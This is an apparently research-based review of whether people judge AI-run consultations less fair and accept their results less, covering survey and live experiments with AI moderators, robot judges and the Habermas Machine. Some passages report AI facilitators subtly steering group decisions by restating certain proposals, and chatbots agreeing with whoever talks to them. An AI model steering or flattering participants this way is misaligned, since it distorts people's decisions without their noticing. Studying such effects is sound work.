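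People also care whether an organiser listens to others. Terwel, Harinck and colleagues (2010) studied this in three experiments with students, using a plan to capture carbon dioxide and store it underground. *Origins and consequences of public trust* (Terwel, 2009) gives the details. In the first experiment, 40 students read that an advisory board had either heard from environmental groups and industry or heard from neither. They then learned whether the board was for or against the plan. Students who thought the board had listened accepted its advice more readily (5.62 versus 4.61 on a seven-point scale). They also trusted the board more, and this trust accounted for much of the difference in acceptance.

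The second experiment, with 80 students, compared hearing both sides with hearing only one. Acceptance averaged 5.54 when the board heard both, 4.59 when it heard only environmental groups and 4.54 when it heard only industry. Students were no more accepting of a process that favoured environmental groups than of one that favoured industry, although other research by Terwel had found that the public trusts environmental groups more. Rasmussen and Reher (2022), in *(Inequality in) Interest Group Involvement and the Legitimacy of Policy Making*, similarly found that in Britain, the United States and Germany, consulting interest groups did less for perceived legitimacy if some types of group took part more than others.

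In the first experiment, the students' own opinions of carbon storage did not change the effect of procedure, contrary to what the Swedish results might suggest. The small samples may explain the difference, but so may the topic. Few students probably had firm views on carbon storage, so procedure may have mattered more to them, as fairness heuristic theory predicts. If so, consultation will do more to win acceptance for an obscure technical clause than for one that already divides people.

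Even a sincere organiser may struggle to convince people on the losing side that they were heard. Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson (2017) combined a survey experiment with a real case and found that politicians gained more acceptance by listening and explaining than by following majority opinion. But this worked only if citizens believed the politicians had paid attention, and people who disliked the policy found that hard to believe.

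### What happens when a government overrules a citizens' assembly?

The French government rejected 53% of the recommendations of its citizens' convention on climate and modified or weakened another 37%, according to Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) in *Scaling Up?*. To find out how people who had not taken part in an assembly would react if a government treated its recommendations this way, they ran a survey experiment with 1,309 adults in Ireland, where assemblies have debated abortion and same-sex marriage.

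Participants said whether they supported a universal basic income of €200 a week, and then read about an invented decision that went against their view. One third read that no assembly had taken part. Another third read that an assembly had recommended what they wanted but had been overruled. The rest read that an assembly had recommended against what they wanted and that the final decision had followed its advice. Half of each group read that parliament made the final decision, and the other half read that voters made it in a referendum.

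| Feature of the process | Change in perceived fairness (0–10) | Change in acceptance (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| An assembly whose advice prevails | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| An assembly whose advice does not prevail | +0.45 | +0.14* |
| A referendum instead of a vote in parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

*Not statistically significant.

An assembly made losers more willing to accept the decision only when its advice prevailed. When the assembly was overruled, most of the benefit disappeared, with no significant difference between overruling by parliament and by voters. Acceptance did not fall below the level without an assembly, so overruling a single recommendation caused no measurable backlash. But in van Dijk and Lefevere's Belgian experiment on transport policy, ignoring an assembly could leave people more dissatisfied than not having one. Germann and colleagues also warn that governments could cause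 a backlash if they overrule assemblies repeatedly.

The design leaves some doubt about why consulting the assembly increased acceptance when its advice prevailed. The decision always went against the participant, so whenever it followed the assembly's advice, the assembly had also disagreed with the participant. People may have accepted the result partly because a group of well-informed citizens had reached the same conclusion. Germann and colleagues checked whether participants had changed their minds about basic income and found no difference between the groups. But a person can keep an opinion and still become less sure that a decision against it is outrageous.

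Among participants told about an assembly, 34% could not correctly recall its recommendation. The conclusions held among participants who remembered everything, but most members of the public follow a consultation even less closely than people who are paid to read about one.

The assembly increased acceptance among people with little trust in politicians, but it made no difference among those with high trust, even when its advice was followed. An organiser that people distrust may therefore have more to gain from consulting them, if it is willing to follow their advice.

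In March 2024 Irish voters rejected two constitutional changes that had grown out of a citizens' assembly on gender equality. The government had changed the assembly's wording, and David Farrell, a political scientist who has advised such assemblies, said this undermined the assembly's work, according to Equality by Lot's *Irish citizen assembly process terminates in rejection by referendum* (2024). Critics also complained that the government had confused voters and rushed the campaign, so we can't tell from this case how much the change in wording mattered.

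### Does fairness cause acceptance?

Governments have applied the theory most widely in policing. Tyler (2015) argues that perceived legitimacy influences whether people obey the law at least as much as fear of punishment does. Surveys consistently find that people who think the police treat them fairly also see the police as more legitimate.

Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, accept these correlations but see little evidence that fairer policing causes people to obey the law more. Their main objection is that people form their views of the police over a lifetime, influenced by family, community and history, so one polite conversation might change very little. Those same influences could lead someone both to distrust the police and to remember an encounter as unfair. Thacher makes a similar point in *The limits of procedural justice*. *Reassessing the Relationship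 Between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* casts doubt on the causal link among young offenders by looking at which came first.

Weisburd and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial in high-crime areas, training some officers in procedural justice but not others. The trained officers treated people more fairly and made many fewer arrests, and crime in their areas fell by 14% relative to areas with untrained officers. Residents of their areas were also less likely to think that the police harassed people or used unnecessary force. But there was no significant difference in how fair or legitimate residents thought the police were. The training seems to have worked, but probably not by raising perceived legitimacy across the neighbourhood.

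Posch's thesis, *Procedural justice theory and the black box of causality*, is more favourable to the theory. Using a randomised trial in Scotland and several online experiments, Posch concludes that perceived fairness accounts for much of the effect of an encounter with the police. Weisburd and colleagues surveyed whole neighbourhoods, where many residents may never have met a trained officer, so the two results are compatible if fair treatment mainly affects those who experience it. In a consultation, those people are the participants.

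### How much acceptance does a point of fairness buy?

If people rate fairness and acceptance on the same scale, the Swedish and Irish experiments allow two estimates of how much acceptance rises with each extra point of perceived fairness. One is the statistical link between the two ratings after controlling for the procedure and the outcome. In the 27 main Swedish experiments, this ranged from 0.27 to 0.61, with a median of 0.40. It may be too high, because acceptance could also raise perceived fairness.

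The other method divides a procedure's effect on acceptance by its effect on perceived fairness. This uses the random assignment, but it assumes that procedures affect acceptance only by seeming fairer.

| Comparison | Gain in acceptance per point of perceived fairness |
|---|---|
| Sweden: voters decide instead of experts or politicians (average of 15 experiments) | 0.31 |
| Ireland: an assembly whose advice does not prevail | 0.31 |
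| Ireland: an assembly whose advice prevails | 0.60 |
| Ireland: a referendum instead of a vote in parliament | 0.79 |

A reasonable working figure for the ratio is 0.4, with a likely range of 0.2 to 0.6. It was only about 0.1 for the Swedish pupils who had a discussion before an expert decided. It was well above the range for the Irish referendum, perhaps because people think voters have a right to decide regardless of whether the process seems fair.

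In the invented example, machine facilitation lowered perceived fairness by half a point on a seven-point scale. If acceptance falls by 0.4 points for each point of perceived fairness lost, it would drop by 0.2 points, or by 0.1 to 0.3 across the range. Based on the Swedish median, not getting the preferred outcome lowers acceptance by about 2 points on the same scale, so the loss from using a machine would be about a tenth as large.

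If acceptance among the 400 disappointed people varies as much as it did in Ireland and roughly follows a bell curve, a fall of 0.2 points would move at most about 5% of them, or around 20 people, from accepting the clause to rejecting it. Across the range, the number is between 10 and 30.

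## Do people judge the same procedure less fair when they are told a machine runs it?

A chatbot or human facilitator that interrupts people or wanders off the subject deserves a low rating. To test whether people rate the same work lower because they think AI did it, researchers change only the source label, which is what they tell participants about who did the work. A drop in ratings when the label changes from a human to AI is an AI penalty. The second premise of the worry about AI-run consultations predicts such a penalty for fairness.

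### Twelve tasks, two labels

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, ran the most direct test for consultations. In February 2025 they gave 1,850 German adults short descriptions of the work involved in running an online discussion. The sample matched the population by age, gender, region and education. The descriptions covered twelve tasks:

| Type of work | Tasks |
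|---|---|
| Recruitment and selection | Choosing a balanced group of participants; identifying topics |
| Information and arguments | Summarising contributions; highlighting key arguments; mapping arguments and areas of agreement; aggregating opinions |
| Moderation | Checking facts; flagging disruptive behaviour; analysing tone and authenticity |
| Facilitation | Using game-like features to engage people; translating; presenting opposing perspectives |

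Each description had two versions, one in which AI did the work and one in which human moderators or translators did. Every person read six randomly chosen descriptions, three with the AI label and three with the human one.

After each description, people rated from 1 to 7 how interested they would be in taking part in such a session. They also rated their agreement with five statements: that the process made it hard for people like them to be heard, that it made the best policy easy to identify, that it ensured a fair discussion, that they trusted it, and that it gave space to diverse views. The researchers reversed the scores for the first statement and averaged all five into an index of expected quality.

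| Rating | Above the midpoint, human label | Above the midpoint, AI label | Gap in average rating (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in taking part | 47.4% | 40.0% | 0.30 (0.26 to 0.34) |
| Expected quality | 56.9% | 47.5% | 0.29 (0.26 to 0.32) |

The penalty is clear but modest. The gap of 0.29 points is about 0.22 standard deviations, so the label accounts for little of the variation in ratings. The index also measures more than fairness, and only one of its five statements mentions fairness by name. Because every participant saw both labels, some may have guessed what the researchers were comparing and exaggerated the difference.

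People were especially reluctant to let AI handle information and arguments, but they rated it about the same as humans for fact-checking. Their reluctance is awkward for organisers because the British government's tools and the Habermas Machine summarise and aggregate, which researchers tend to consider AI's most promising uses in deliberation. The difference surprised Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, who thought AI was less suited to checking facts than to sorting arguments. People may object less to AI fact-checking because they can look up a disputed fact elsewhere, whereas choosing which arguments to highlight involves judging whose views matter. The experiment did not test this explanation, and the comparison between tasks was exploratory.

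### Who showed the penalty?

The penalty depended on people's attitudes to AI, but not on their general attitudes to technology. The researchers measured concern about AI by averaging how strongly people agreed, on a seven-point scale, that it threatens jobs, human control and other things. Each extra point of concern widened the gap in expected quality by 0.14. For someone average in all respects, the gap would be 0.29. It would be 0.01 for someone two points less concerned but otherwise average, and 0.57 for someone two points more concerned.

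The gap narrowed by 0.10 for each point of belief in AI's benefits, and by 0.12 for each point on a scale of how far people thought AI could have human traits, such as humour or a sense of morals. People who used AI more were slightly more willing to join an AI-run session, but they did not expect it to be any better. Familiarity with chatbots may therefore do little by itself to change how good people expect an AI-run consultation to be.

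The researchers also asked 761 people who had shown little or no interest in at least one AI-run session to explain why. About 45% mentioned distrust or fear of AI, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans. (An OpenAI model sorted the answers into categories.)

The drop in interest is a problem even before people decide whether to accept the result. If stated interest predicted who would turn up, an organiser using AI would have to invite about 19% more people to get the same number of participants (47.4 ÷ 40.0 ≈ 1.19). Those who stayed away would disproportionately be people who worry about AI. This might matter little in a consultation on bus routes, but it could change the result of one on how an AI assistant should behave, because people who fear AI may also want stricter limits on what it reports. The invented example assumes that its two consultations produce the same clause,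 but a real company could not count on that unless it checked participants' attitudes to AI and recruited more of those who worry about it.

### The same message from a person and a machine

When people are only told about "AI tools", they have to imagine how well the tools work. *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation*, a project whose collaborators include Mirta Galesic and Joshua Becker, avoids this by showing people a facilitator's messages. Participants read a heated exchange between two people, for example about whether companies or consumers should take responsibility for the environment. They then read a message from a facilitator trying to calm things down. The facilitator was labelled as either AI or human, and the wording was identical under both labels. The researchers tried ten kinds of message and asked people to rate the facilitator's legitimacy, fairness, effectiveness, warmth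 and competence, and their own willingness to engage.

People rated an AI facilitator lower on competence as well as warmth. If they had rated it lower only on warmth, an organiser could have given AI the analytical work and left the sensitive conversations to people. The German results also count against that plan, since people were most reluctant about AI doing the analytical work. The project's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so we cannot use them to estimate how much acceptance a consultation would lose by using AI.

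People preferred facilitator messages that acknowledged feelings, looked for common ground or encouraged each side to see the other's perspective. They least liked being told what other people do or what the community expects. Whether an AI label matters can also depend on the purpose of the message. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), the label made people who sent thanks or an apology seem less warm, but made no significant difference for people who were bragging or blaming.

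### Robot judges

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, had already found a penalty in a setting with much higher stakes. Their first experiment, in September 2020, had 1,710 American participants. Each read about a man who lost his case and was refused a refund for a camera, refused bail, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers also randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether people could follow how the decision-maker had weighed each factor. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. A second experiment, with 5,086 people in March 2021, used only the bail case.

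| Change in the procedure | Effect on fairness, first experiment | Effect on fairness, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| People can follow the reasoning | +0.31 | +0.30 |

The gap did not differ significantly between a case about a camera refund and one about a prison sentence. In the second experiment, the combined benefits of a hearing and understandable reasoning almost exactly equal the gap (0.29 + 0.30 = 0.59). Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting", meaning that a robot court with both features seems about as fair as a human court with neither.

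But human judges benefited from these features too, so they were still rated fairer whenever both courts offered the same ones. A machine can make up the difference only if the human alternative is worse in some other way. That may often be true of consultations. An AI interviewer that hears everyone out could compete well with a team of officials who skim written replies, even if people would rate it less fair than a human interviewer with the same amount of time.

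To find reasons for the gap, Chen and colleagues also asked participants how accurate and thorough they thought the decision-maker was, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had been able to make his case (voice). Doubts about accuracy accounted for about 29% of the gap, doubts about thoroughness for 27%, understanding for 12%, and voice for only 2%. These estimates depend on the strong assumption that nothing unmeasured influenced both the doubts and the fairness ratings. Participants were also guessing at John's feelings, which is different from having their own say.

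Still, the pattern is surprising, because recognition seemed harder for a machine to provide. Here people mostly doubted that the machine would do the job properly, even though the researchers had described it as highly accurate. If the same is true of consultations, publishing evidence that an AI summary is accurate could improve perceived fairness more than making the interviewer sound friendlier.

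The robot judge also made the decision itself, and the job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment disliked having an AI decide. So the fairness penalty for the robot judge is probably larger than for an AI interviewer or moderator.

### What happens when the machine makes a mistake?

In all of these experiments, people had little way of checking how good the work was. *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) let participants compare predictions with outcomes. It showed 179 Americans the profiles of ten loan applicants, each with a prediction of whether the applicant would repay. About half the participants were told the predictions came from a "credit analyst", and the rest were told they came from a "statistical model". After judging each prediction, participants learned whether the applicant had repaid.

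The predictions were the same under both labels, and four of the ten were wrong because the person predicted to default had repaid. In one version, the errors were split equally between men and women. In the other, they affected all four women who had repaid and none of the men.

By the end, people rated the model 0.33 standard deviations less fair than the analyst. They also thought it was less accurate and harder to understand, although they had seen the same information. Before the first mistake, their ratings of the two did not differ significantly. This suggests that seeing a model perform well might keep people from judging it more harshly than an analyst, but the evidence is weak because people saw only about two predictions before that mistake.

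The type of mistake also mattered. After a first error in the version biased against women, the model's fairness rating fell 0.43 standard deviations further than the analyst's. After an unbiased error, the declines did not differ significantly. Two people who had seen the analyst reject every creditworthy woman still praised the analyst as fair. By the end, participants rated a biased human about as highly as an unbiased algorithm.

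An organiser should therefore worry about more than the average quality of an AI summary. If participants discover that the summary drops arguments made mainly by people who write in non-standard English, they may judge the company more harshly than if a tired note-taker had left out the same arguments. Publishing the summary next to the original replies would make such mistakes easier to find, so a company should look for them first.

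The penalties in these experiments are easier to compare in standard deviations, because the rating scales differ:

| Experiment | What the AI did | Penalty, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Jungherr and Rauchfleisch | Helped to run a discussion | 0.22 |
| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | Decided a legal case | about 0.24 |
| Chen and colleagues, second experiment | Decided on bail | about 0.33 |
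| Mok and colleagues | Predicted loan repayment | 0.33 |

The figures for robot judges are estimates from the published standard errors, and the German figure covers expected quality, not just fairness. The figures are close, given how much the tasks, countries and methods differ. The second premise is right about the direction of the effect, at least for people who judge from a label or a description.

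### When do people trust a machine to be neutral?

People are more likely to rate a machine above a person on neutrality than on any other part of procedural justice, because they know that humans have favourites.

Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*, asked 118 people to imagine applying for jobs at two companies, one where an experienced manager would assess them and one where an AI system would. Participants rated which they thought more impartial on a scale from −10 (the manager) to +10 (the AI). On average, they thought the AI was more impartial (+4.2), but 77% would rather have the manager assess them.

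Participants also thought they had a better chance of getting the job with the manager, and one complained that a machine would ignore their charm. Nearly all of those who chose the AI said it would be less biased. People seem to like impartiality in general but would also like an exception for themselves.

A second experiment tested what happens when people have reason to suspect the human decision-maker of bias. Its 369 participants answered questions about decisions on hiring, lay-offs, university admissions and loans. The human favoured people with certain characteristics, and participants learned that they had those characteristics, lacked them, or could not know whether they had them.

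| What people knew about the human's bias | Chose the human | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| It would help them | 63% | 37% |
| It would hurt them | 19% | 81% |
| It could help or hurt them | 37% | 63% |

Perceived neutrality can thus outweigh distrust of machines when people expect a human to be biased against them, or know the human is biased but not in which direction. The researchers told people that the AI ignored characteristics such as gender and age, which made the choice easier than it would be in real life, where few people would believe an AI company that claimed this.

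In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a study of public opinion on using AI in legal disputes, some respondents valued AI's neutrality but worried that it depends on the information people give it and is easy to manipulate. Some had noticed that chatbots tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. A moderator that did this would not be usefully neutral, because opponents could each believe it had taken their side.

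In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), one participant thought that AI could reduce the advantage of having something in common with an interviewer. Another took an AI interview as a sign that the company "didn't have time to sit down". Some opinions rested on mistaken ideas about the technology. One participant thought AI suited standardised interviews because it would stick to a script, but this bot improvised most of what it said.

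These results suggest that AI will help most where people already distrust the humans who would otherwise run the process. A town council with a reputation for favouring developers might gain from an AI moderator that an independent body supplies and checks. An AI company has a harder task, because its staff trained the model and wrote its instructions. People who suspect the staff of steering the discussion towards a clause that suits the company can suspect the model of the same thing. On the other hand, participants in a consultation are not competing for a job, so they have less to gain from charming a human facilitator. This removes one of the reasons that people in the hiring experiment gave for preferring a person.

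### What would the penalty cost the company?

For the 400 people whom the invented company's clause disappoints, the expected loss of acceptance from using AI is:

loss of acceptance = fairness gap × change in acceptance per point of fairness

Based on the Swedish and Irish figures, the weight of fairness on acceptance is about 0.4 (likely range 0.2 to 0.6), and each 0.1-point drop in perceived fairness moves at most about 10 of the 400 from accepting the clause to rejecting it. The table applies this estimate to the three gaps that researchers measured on seven-point scales.

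| Fairness gap | Loss if the weight is 0.2 | Loss if the weight is 0.4 | Loss if the weight is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 (German discussions) | 0.06 points, 6 people | 0.12 points, 12 people | 0.17 points, 17 people |
| 0.47 (robot judges, first experiment) | 0.09 points, 9 people | 0.19 points, 19 people | 0.28 points, 28 people |
| 0.58 (robot judges, second experiment) | 0.12 points, 12 people | 0.23 points, 23 people | 0.35 points, 35 people |

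The German gap is the best guide because it concerns the right kind of work and leaves open who makes the decision. It gives a central estimate of a loss of 12 people out of 400, or 3%, which is about a seventeenth of the loss from not getting the preferred outcome. The company would therefore gain far more acceptance by finding a clause that disappointed fewer people than by replacing its AI with human facilitators.

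This estimate treats the German index of expected quality as a measure of fairness. It also assumes that a loss of fairness caused by a machine affects acceptance as much as one caused by letting experts decide instead of voters. None of the experiments on source labels tested whether the label changed people's acceptance of a decision they disliked. The formula would also miss any loss of acceptance that occurs when a machine puts people off without seeming unfair, for example if they take its use as a sign that the company couldn't be bothered to talk to them.

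The German participants judged one task at a time, while the invented company uses AI for interviewing, moderating and drafting. If the penalties for the three tasks added up in full, the gap would be 0.87 points and the loss about 35 people. The penalties probably overlap, because someone who distrusts AI objects to each task partly for the same reasons.

The loss would also be larger if the disappointed people were unusually worried about AI, as they could plausibly be when a clause covers what an assistant reports to the authorities. For people two points more worried than average, the German gap is 0.57, which gives about 23 people instead of 12. But some people will never notice who ran the consultation. About a third of Irish participants could not recall the assembly's advice. If a third of the 400 did not notice that AI ran the consultation, the central estimate would fall from 12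 people to 8.

### What imagined scenarios cannot show

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch argue that their participants' lack of experience strengthens the design. Someone invited to an AI-run discussion has usually never been in one, and must decide from a short description whether to go. An experiment that pays people to take part in a discussion would miss those who would have stayed at home. But participants could say a session sounded interesting without committing to attend, and the experiment did not check whether anyone would accept a real invitation. Income and education did not predict interest in taking part, perhaps because people don't think about time and money until they have to spend them.

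A scenario also cannot show how people react once they have used the system. A German reader may find the real interviewer better or worse than expected, depending on whether they had imagined a clumsy customer-service bot or a neutral expert. In live online discussions, telling people that a moderator was an AI barely changed how representative they thought the discussion was (*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, 2025).

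Opinions of AI also change quickly. Chen and colleagues ran their experiments before most people had talked to a capable chatbot, and the German survey took place in early 2025. People outside Germany may be more or less comfortable with AI.

The scenarios are more realistic for users of the assistant who never take part in the consultation. They will judge it much as the German participants did, from a brief description and their existing opinions of AI.

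## Does the penalty persist once people take part?

The AI penalty in surveys comes from people who only imagine an AI running the consultation. Participants can judge the AI by what it does, which could make them rate it more or less favorably. Researchers need live sessions to find out, ideally with the same software running under different labels.

Software was moderating discussions before large language models could. *Reason Against the Machine* (2021), a review of online deliberation, describes a platform from 2018 on which an automated moderator enforced a speaking queue and nudged people to follow the agenda. Stanford's version, the subject of *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, works best with 8 to 15 people. It manages the queue and the agenda without posing as a moderator, so that the group feels it is running its own conversation. People have little reason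 to distrust a queue, but a language model that writes messages is a harder test of their trust because its words can affect what the group thinks.

### The same moderator under different labels

*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* reports the closest live equivalent to the survey experiments. In its second study, 2,611 people in groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing by text chat whether healthcare should use AI. In some groups, a bot checked the chat after two, five and eight minutes against a list of arguments drawn from 66 experts, then posted one that nobody had made, starting with "Have you considered". The bot was named "Alex" and was either unlabelled or labelled as a moderator, an AI moderator or an AI participant. The other groups had no bot.

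Afterwards, people rated how well the discussion represented their views, how freely they could speak, and whether it covered many groups' perspectives. The researchers averaged these answers into a measure of representativeness and asked separately about the opportunity to contribute.

| Label | Representativeness, compared with no bot (standard deviations) | Opportunity to contribute, compared with no bot (standard deviations) |
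|---|---|---|
| Moderator | −0.19 | −0.20 |
| AI moderator | −0.19 | −0.16 |
| No label (seems to be a participant) | −0.07* | −0.14 |
| AI participant | −0.15 | −0.12 |

*Not statistically significant.

People liked the discussion slightly less when the bot was in it, but calling the moderator an AI made almost no further difference. That label changed ratings of representativeness by −0.008 standard deviations. The published p-values imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.13 to +0.11, which excludes a penalty as large as the 0.22 in the German survey. The true interval is probably somewhat wider, because members of a group influence each other's ratings.

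Based on the survey figures, the company in the invented example would lose the acceptance of about 12 of the 400 disappointed people by using AI. If the live result applies to this example, the expected loss is less than one person, or about seven people at the pessimistic end of the interval (12 × 0.13 ÷ 0.22).

This is only one experiment, and its bot played a small role. Some participants may also have guessed that a "moderator" who posted three messages with the same stock opening was a machine. If so, the experiment partly compared a declared AI with a suspected one.

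The ratings were also a poor guide to the bot's effect on the discussion. Groups with the AI moderator made 16.6 distinct arguments on average, compared with 15.4 in groups without a bot, yet they rated their discussions as less representative. An organiser who relied only on the ratings would drop a tool that had broadened the debate.

### Dividing money with an AI facilitator

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave the facilitator more to do. In November 2025, they asked groups of three to help decide how to split $7,200 among nine charities. Across two experiments, 879 people completed three rounds each. In every round, the members privately divided a budget among three charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, and then divided it again. Groups whose members agreed more had more weight in the final donation. Participants knew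 when an AI was present.

The first experiment, with 204 people, compared three models given the same short instruction to help the group agree. In the second, 675 people had one round without a facilitator and two rounds, each with a different version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version summarised the discussion, and the other stepped in when it detected any of six problems, such as uneven participation or hasty agreement.

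| Second experiment | No facilitator | Summarising facilitator | Problem-spotting facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in consensus score (0–100) | 7.1 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Felt heard and understood (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Messages from the three people, per round | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality in messages per person (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |

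Facilitation did not significantly increase consensus, which had little room to rise because the median group without a facilitator ended with a perfect score.

Parisi and colleagues report that people preferred a round with a facilitator significantly more often than the round without one. But two of the three rounds had a facilitator, so random choices would favor a facilitated round two-thirds of the time. Among people who preferred no facilitator, the researchers counted 239 comments about how much the group already agreed. If each comment came from a different person, at least 35% of people preferred no facilitator, which is close to the one-third expected by chance. The result is better evidence that people tolerated the AI than that they wanted it.

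Many of those who preferred a facilitator praised it for including everyone. This theme came up 90 times for the summarising version and 106 times for the problem-spotting one. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion" because people contributed no more equally than before, and each group wrote about one message fewer per round.

That may be too strong. A summary can include a quiet person's point without that person typing more, which message counts would miss. The comments came from people who liked the facilitator, whereas everyone rated how heard they felt. Some may have felt more included while others felt interrupted, and 71 comments asked for the summarising version to interrupt less. Other designs may do more for participation, as the title of *Conversational agents enhance women's contribution in online debates* suggests. Parisi and colleagues also say that facilitation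 increased trust in the process, but they list no survey question about trust.

In the first experiment, GPT-5 mini wrote 579 words per round, nearly six times as many as the three people combined, while Claude 4.5 Haiku wrote 226. People preferred GPT-5 mini, but on average they felt slightly more heard with Haiku (4.3 versus 4.1 out of 5). The gap is small and could be due to chance, but an organiser who wants people to feel heard should ask them about that directly, not just which facilitator they liked.

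### When agreement stays the same and the result changes

In the charity experiments, facilitation left consensus unchanged but changed where the money went. The average share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with the problem-spotting facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. An equal split among the three charities would give each about 33%, so the larger shift is about a sixth of an equal share. These results cast doubt on the assumption, behind the worry about AI-run consultations, that a machine and a human would produce the same clause.

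Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and searching many charities for differences can turn up false ones. But the shift is unlikely to be a false positive of this kind, because nine charities and two facilitators give 18 comparisons, and a p-value below 0.001 stays below 0.02 when multiplied by 18. The test may still overstate the certainty if it treats members of the same group as independent.

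The researchers think the facilitators steered groups mainly by repeating people's proposals, which gave unusual ones more prominence. In one session from the first experiment, a participant suggested giving 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to housing for orphans. Another suggested giving 50% to each animal charity and nothing to the orphans, but offered to change. The facilitator restated both proposals, asked whether the group would be comfortable with the more extreme split, and asked again after one person accepted. It also invited someone to argue for a token share for the orphans. Nothing it wrote was obviously biased, which makes this kind of influence hard for participants to notice.

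Human facilitators also repeat some proposals more than others, and the experiments didn't include any for comparison. But the AI's habits are more worrying at scale. Suppose each of the invented company's 100 human facilitators shifts a table's result by about 5.5 points in a random direction. The shifts mostly cancel, so the average is typically off by about 0.55 points (5.5 ÷ √100). If one model runs all 100 tables and shifts each result by 5.5 points in the same direction, the average moves by the full 5.5. Human facilitators can share a bias too, so the real difference would be smaller.

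Steering by the AI could lower acceptance more than the AI label does. Even at the survey-based estimate, the label lowers acceptance by about 0.12 points for each of the 400 disappointed people, or 48 points in total. Not getting the preferred outcome lowers a person's acceptance by about 2 points, so if the AI steered the company to a clause that disappointed 24 more people, the loss would be as large (24 × 2 = 48). A facilitator that led the company to a clause with wider support could just as easily offset the label's effect.

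AI doesn't always change what people want. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested an assistant that suggested wordings to one person in a divisive political conversation. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and neither person's policy positions changed. The user could edit or ignore every suggestion, which may explain part of the difference from the charity experiments, where nobody could edit the facilitator's summary before the group read it.

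### Writing a statement with the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine is designed solely to find words that a group will endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Groups of about five spent about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

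Each person first spent five minutes writing an opinion, typically of about 65 words. The system then ran its simulated election among 16 draft statements. To predict the votes, a model trained on earlier participants' rankings gave each draft a score for each person. In the type of model it uses, if two drafts have scores *a* and *b*, the chance that the person prefers the first is:

probability = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

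A one-point lead therefore means a 73% chance. The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the drafts in pairs, which stops near-duplicates from splitting the vote. If people could only name a favourite, three similar versions of a popular statement could divide its supporters and let a less popular one win.

The members ranked several winning statements themselves and criticised the top one in private. After a second round that incorporated their criticisms, each member chose between the original winner and the revised statement. They preferred the revision 64–68% of the time.

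To test whether people preferred the revision simply because they had worked on it, the researchers had 245 people write criticisms and then rank revisions, some of which used their criticisms and some of which ignored them. People preferred the revisions that used their criticisms. Their input therefore improved the result, and on the instrumental account, that is what people want from having a say.

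In a comparison with human mediators, one member of each of 75 groups wrote a statement for the others, and people preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had instructions and the promise of a bonus, but they were not professionals. They came from the same pool as the other participants, and agreement rose about as much with their help as with the machine's, according to *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong. The comparison also didn't test whether people cared who wrote the statement.

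The evidence that the machine was more impartial comes from 155 outside raters. They thought its statements were less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion, but no better at summarising everyone's views fairly.

### Did people feel influenced?

Participants knew an algorithm had written the group statements. In 30% of cases, they said after the discussion that their view had moved closer to the group's, and in 60% they reported no change. Two-thirds of the time, they thought the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original text. In one set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 23% to 39%.

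The machine's statements seem to have caused the rise in agreement, because agreement did not rise among another 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions. It is less clear whether good arguments or the machine's framing of the issue persuaded people. Majorities grew in 29–32% of discussions and minorities in 20–26%, so opinion tended to move towards the larger side. However, the revised statements slightly overweighted minority opinions, giving them a weight of 36% when minorities made up 29% of the members on average.

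Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to match the British population. Different groups moved in the same direction on some topics. Support for reducing the prison population, for instance, rose from 60% to 75%. They found no significant link between how far a group's statements leaned towards one side and how many of its members moved that way. But the 95% confidence interval for that link runs from about −0.04 to +0.26, so some steering is possible.

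The article doesn't report whether people felt pressure to agree. The design removes one source of pressure, because people wrote to the machine in private and never had to defend a view in front of the group. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues say this privacy may make people more candid but also gives them little chance to build trust or empathy with each other. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, likewise argues that AI should strengthen the human side of deliberation.

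Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a different problem in a May 2025 letter to *Science*. According to MINT's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, they suggested that people may trust the machine because they think it is objective and misunderstand the choices behind it, such as how it ranks statements. If so, the AI label may have raised the ratings, and explaining the system properly could lower them. The original experiments can't show whether this happened, because they did not vary what people knew about the system's design.

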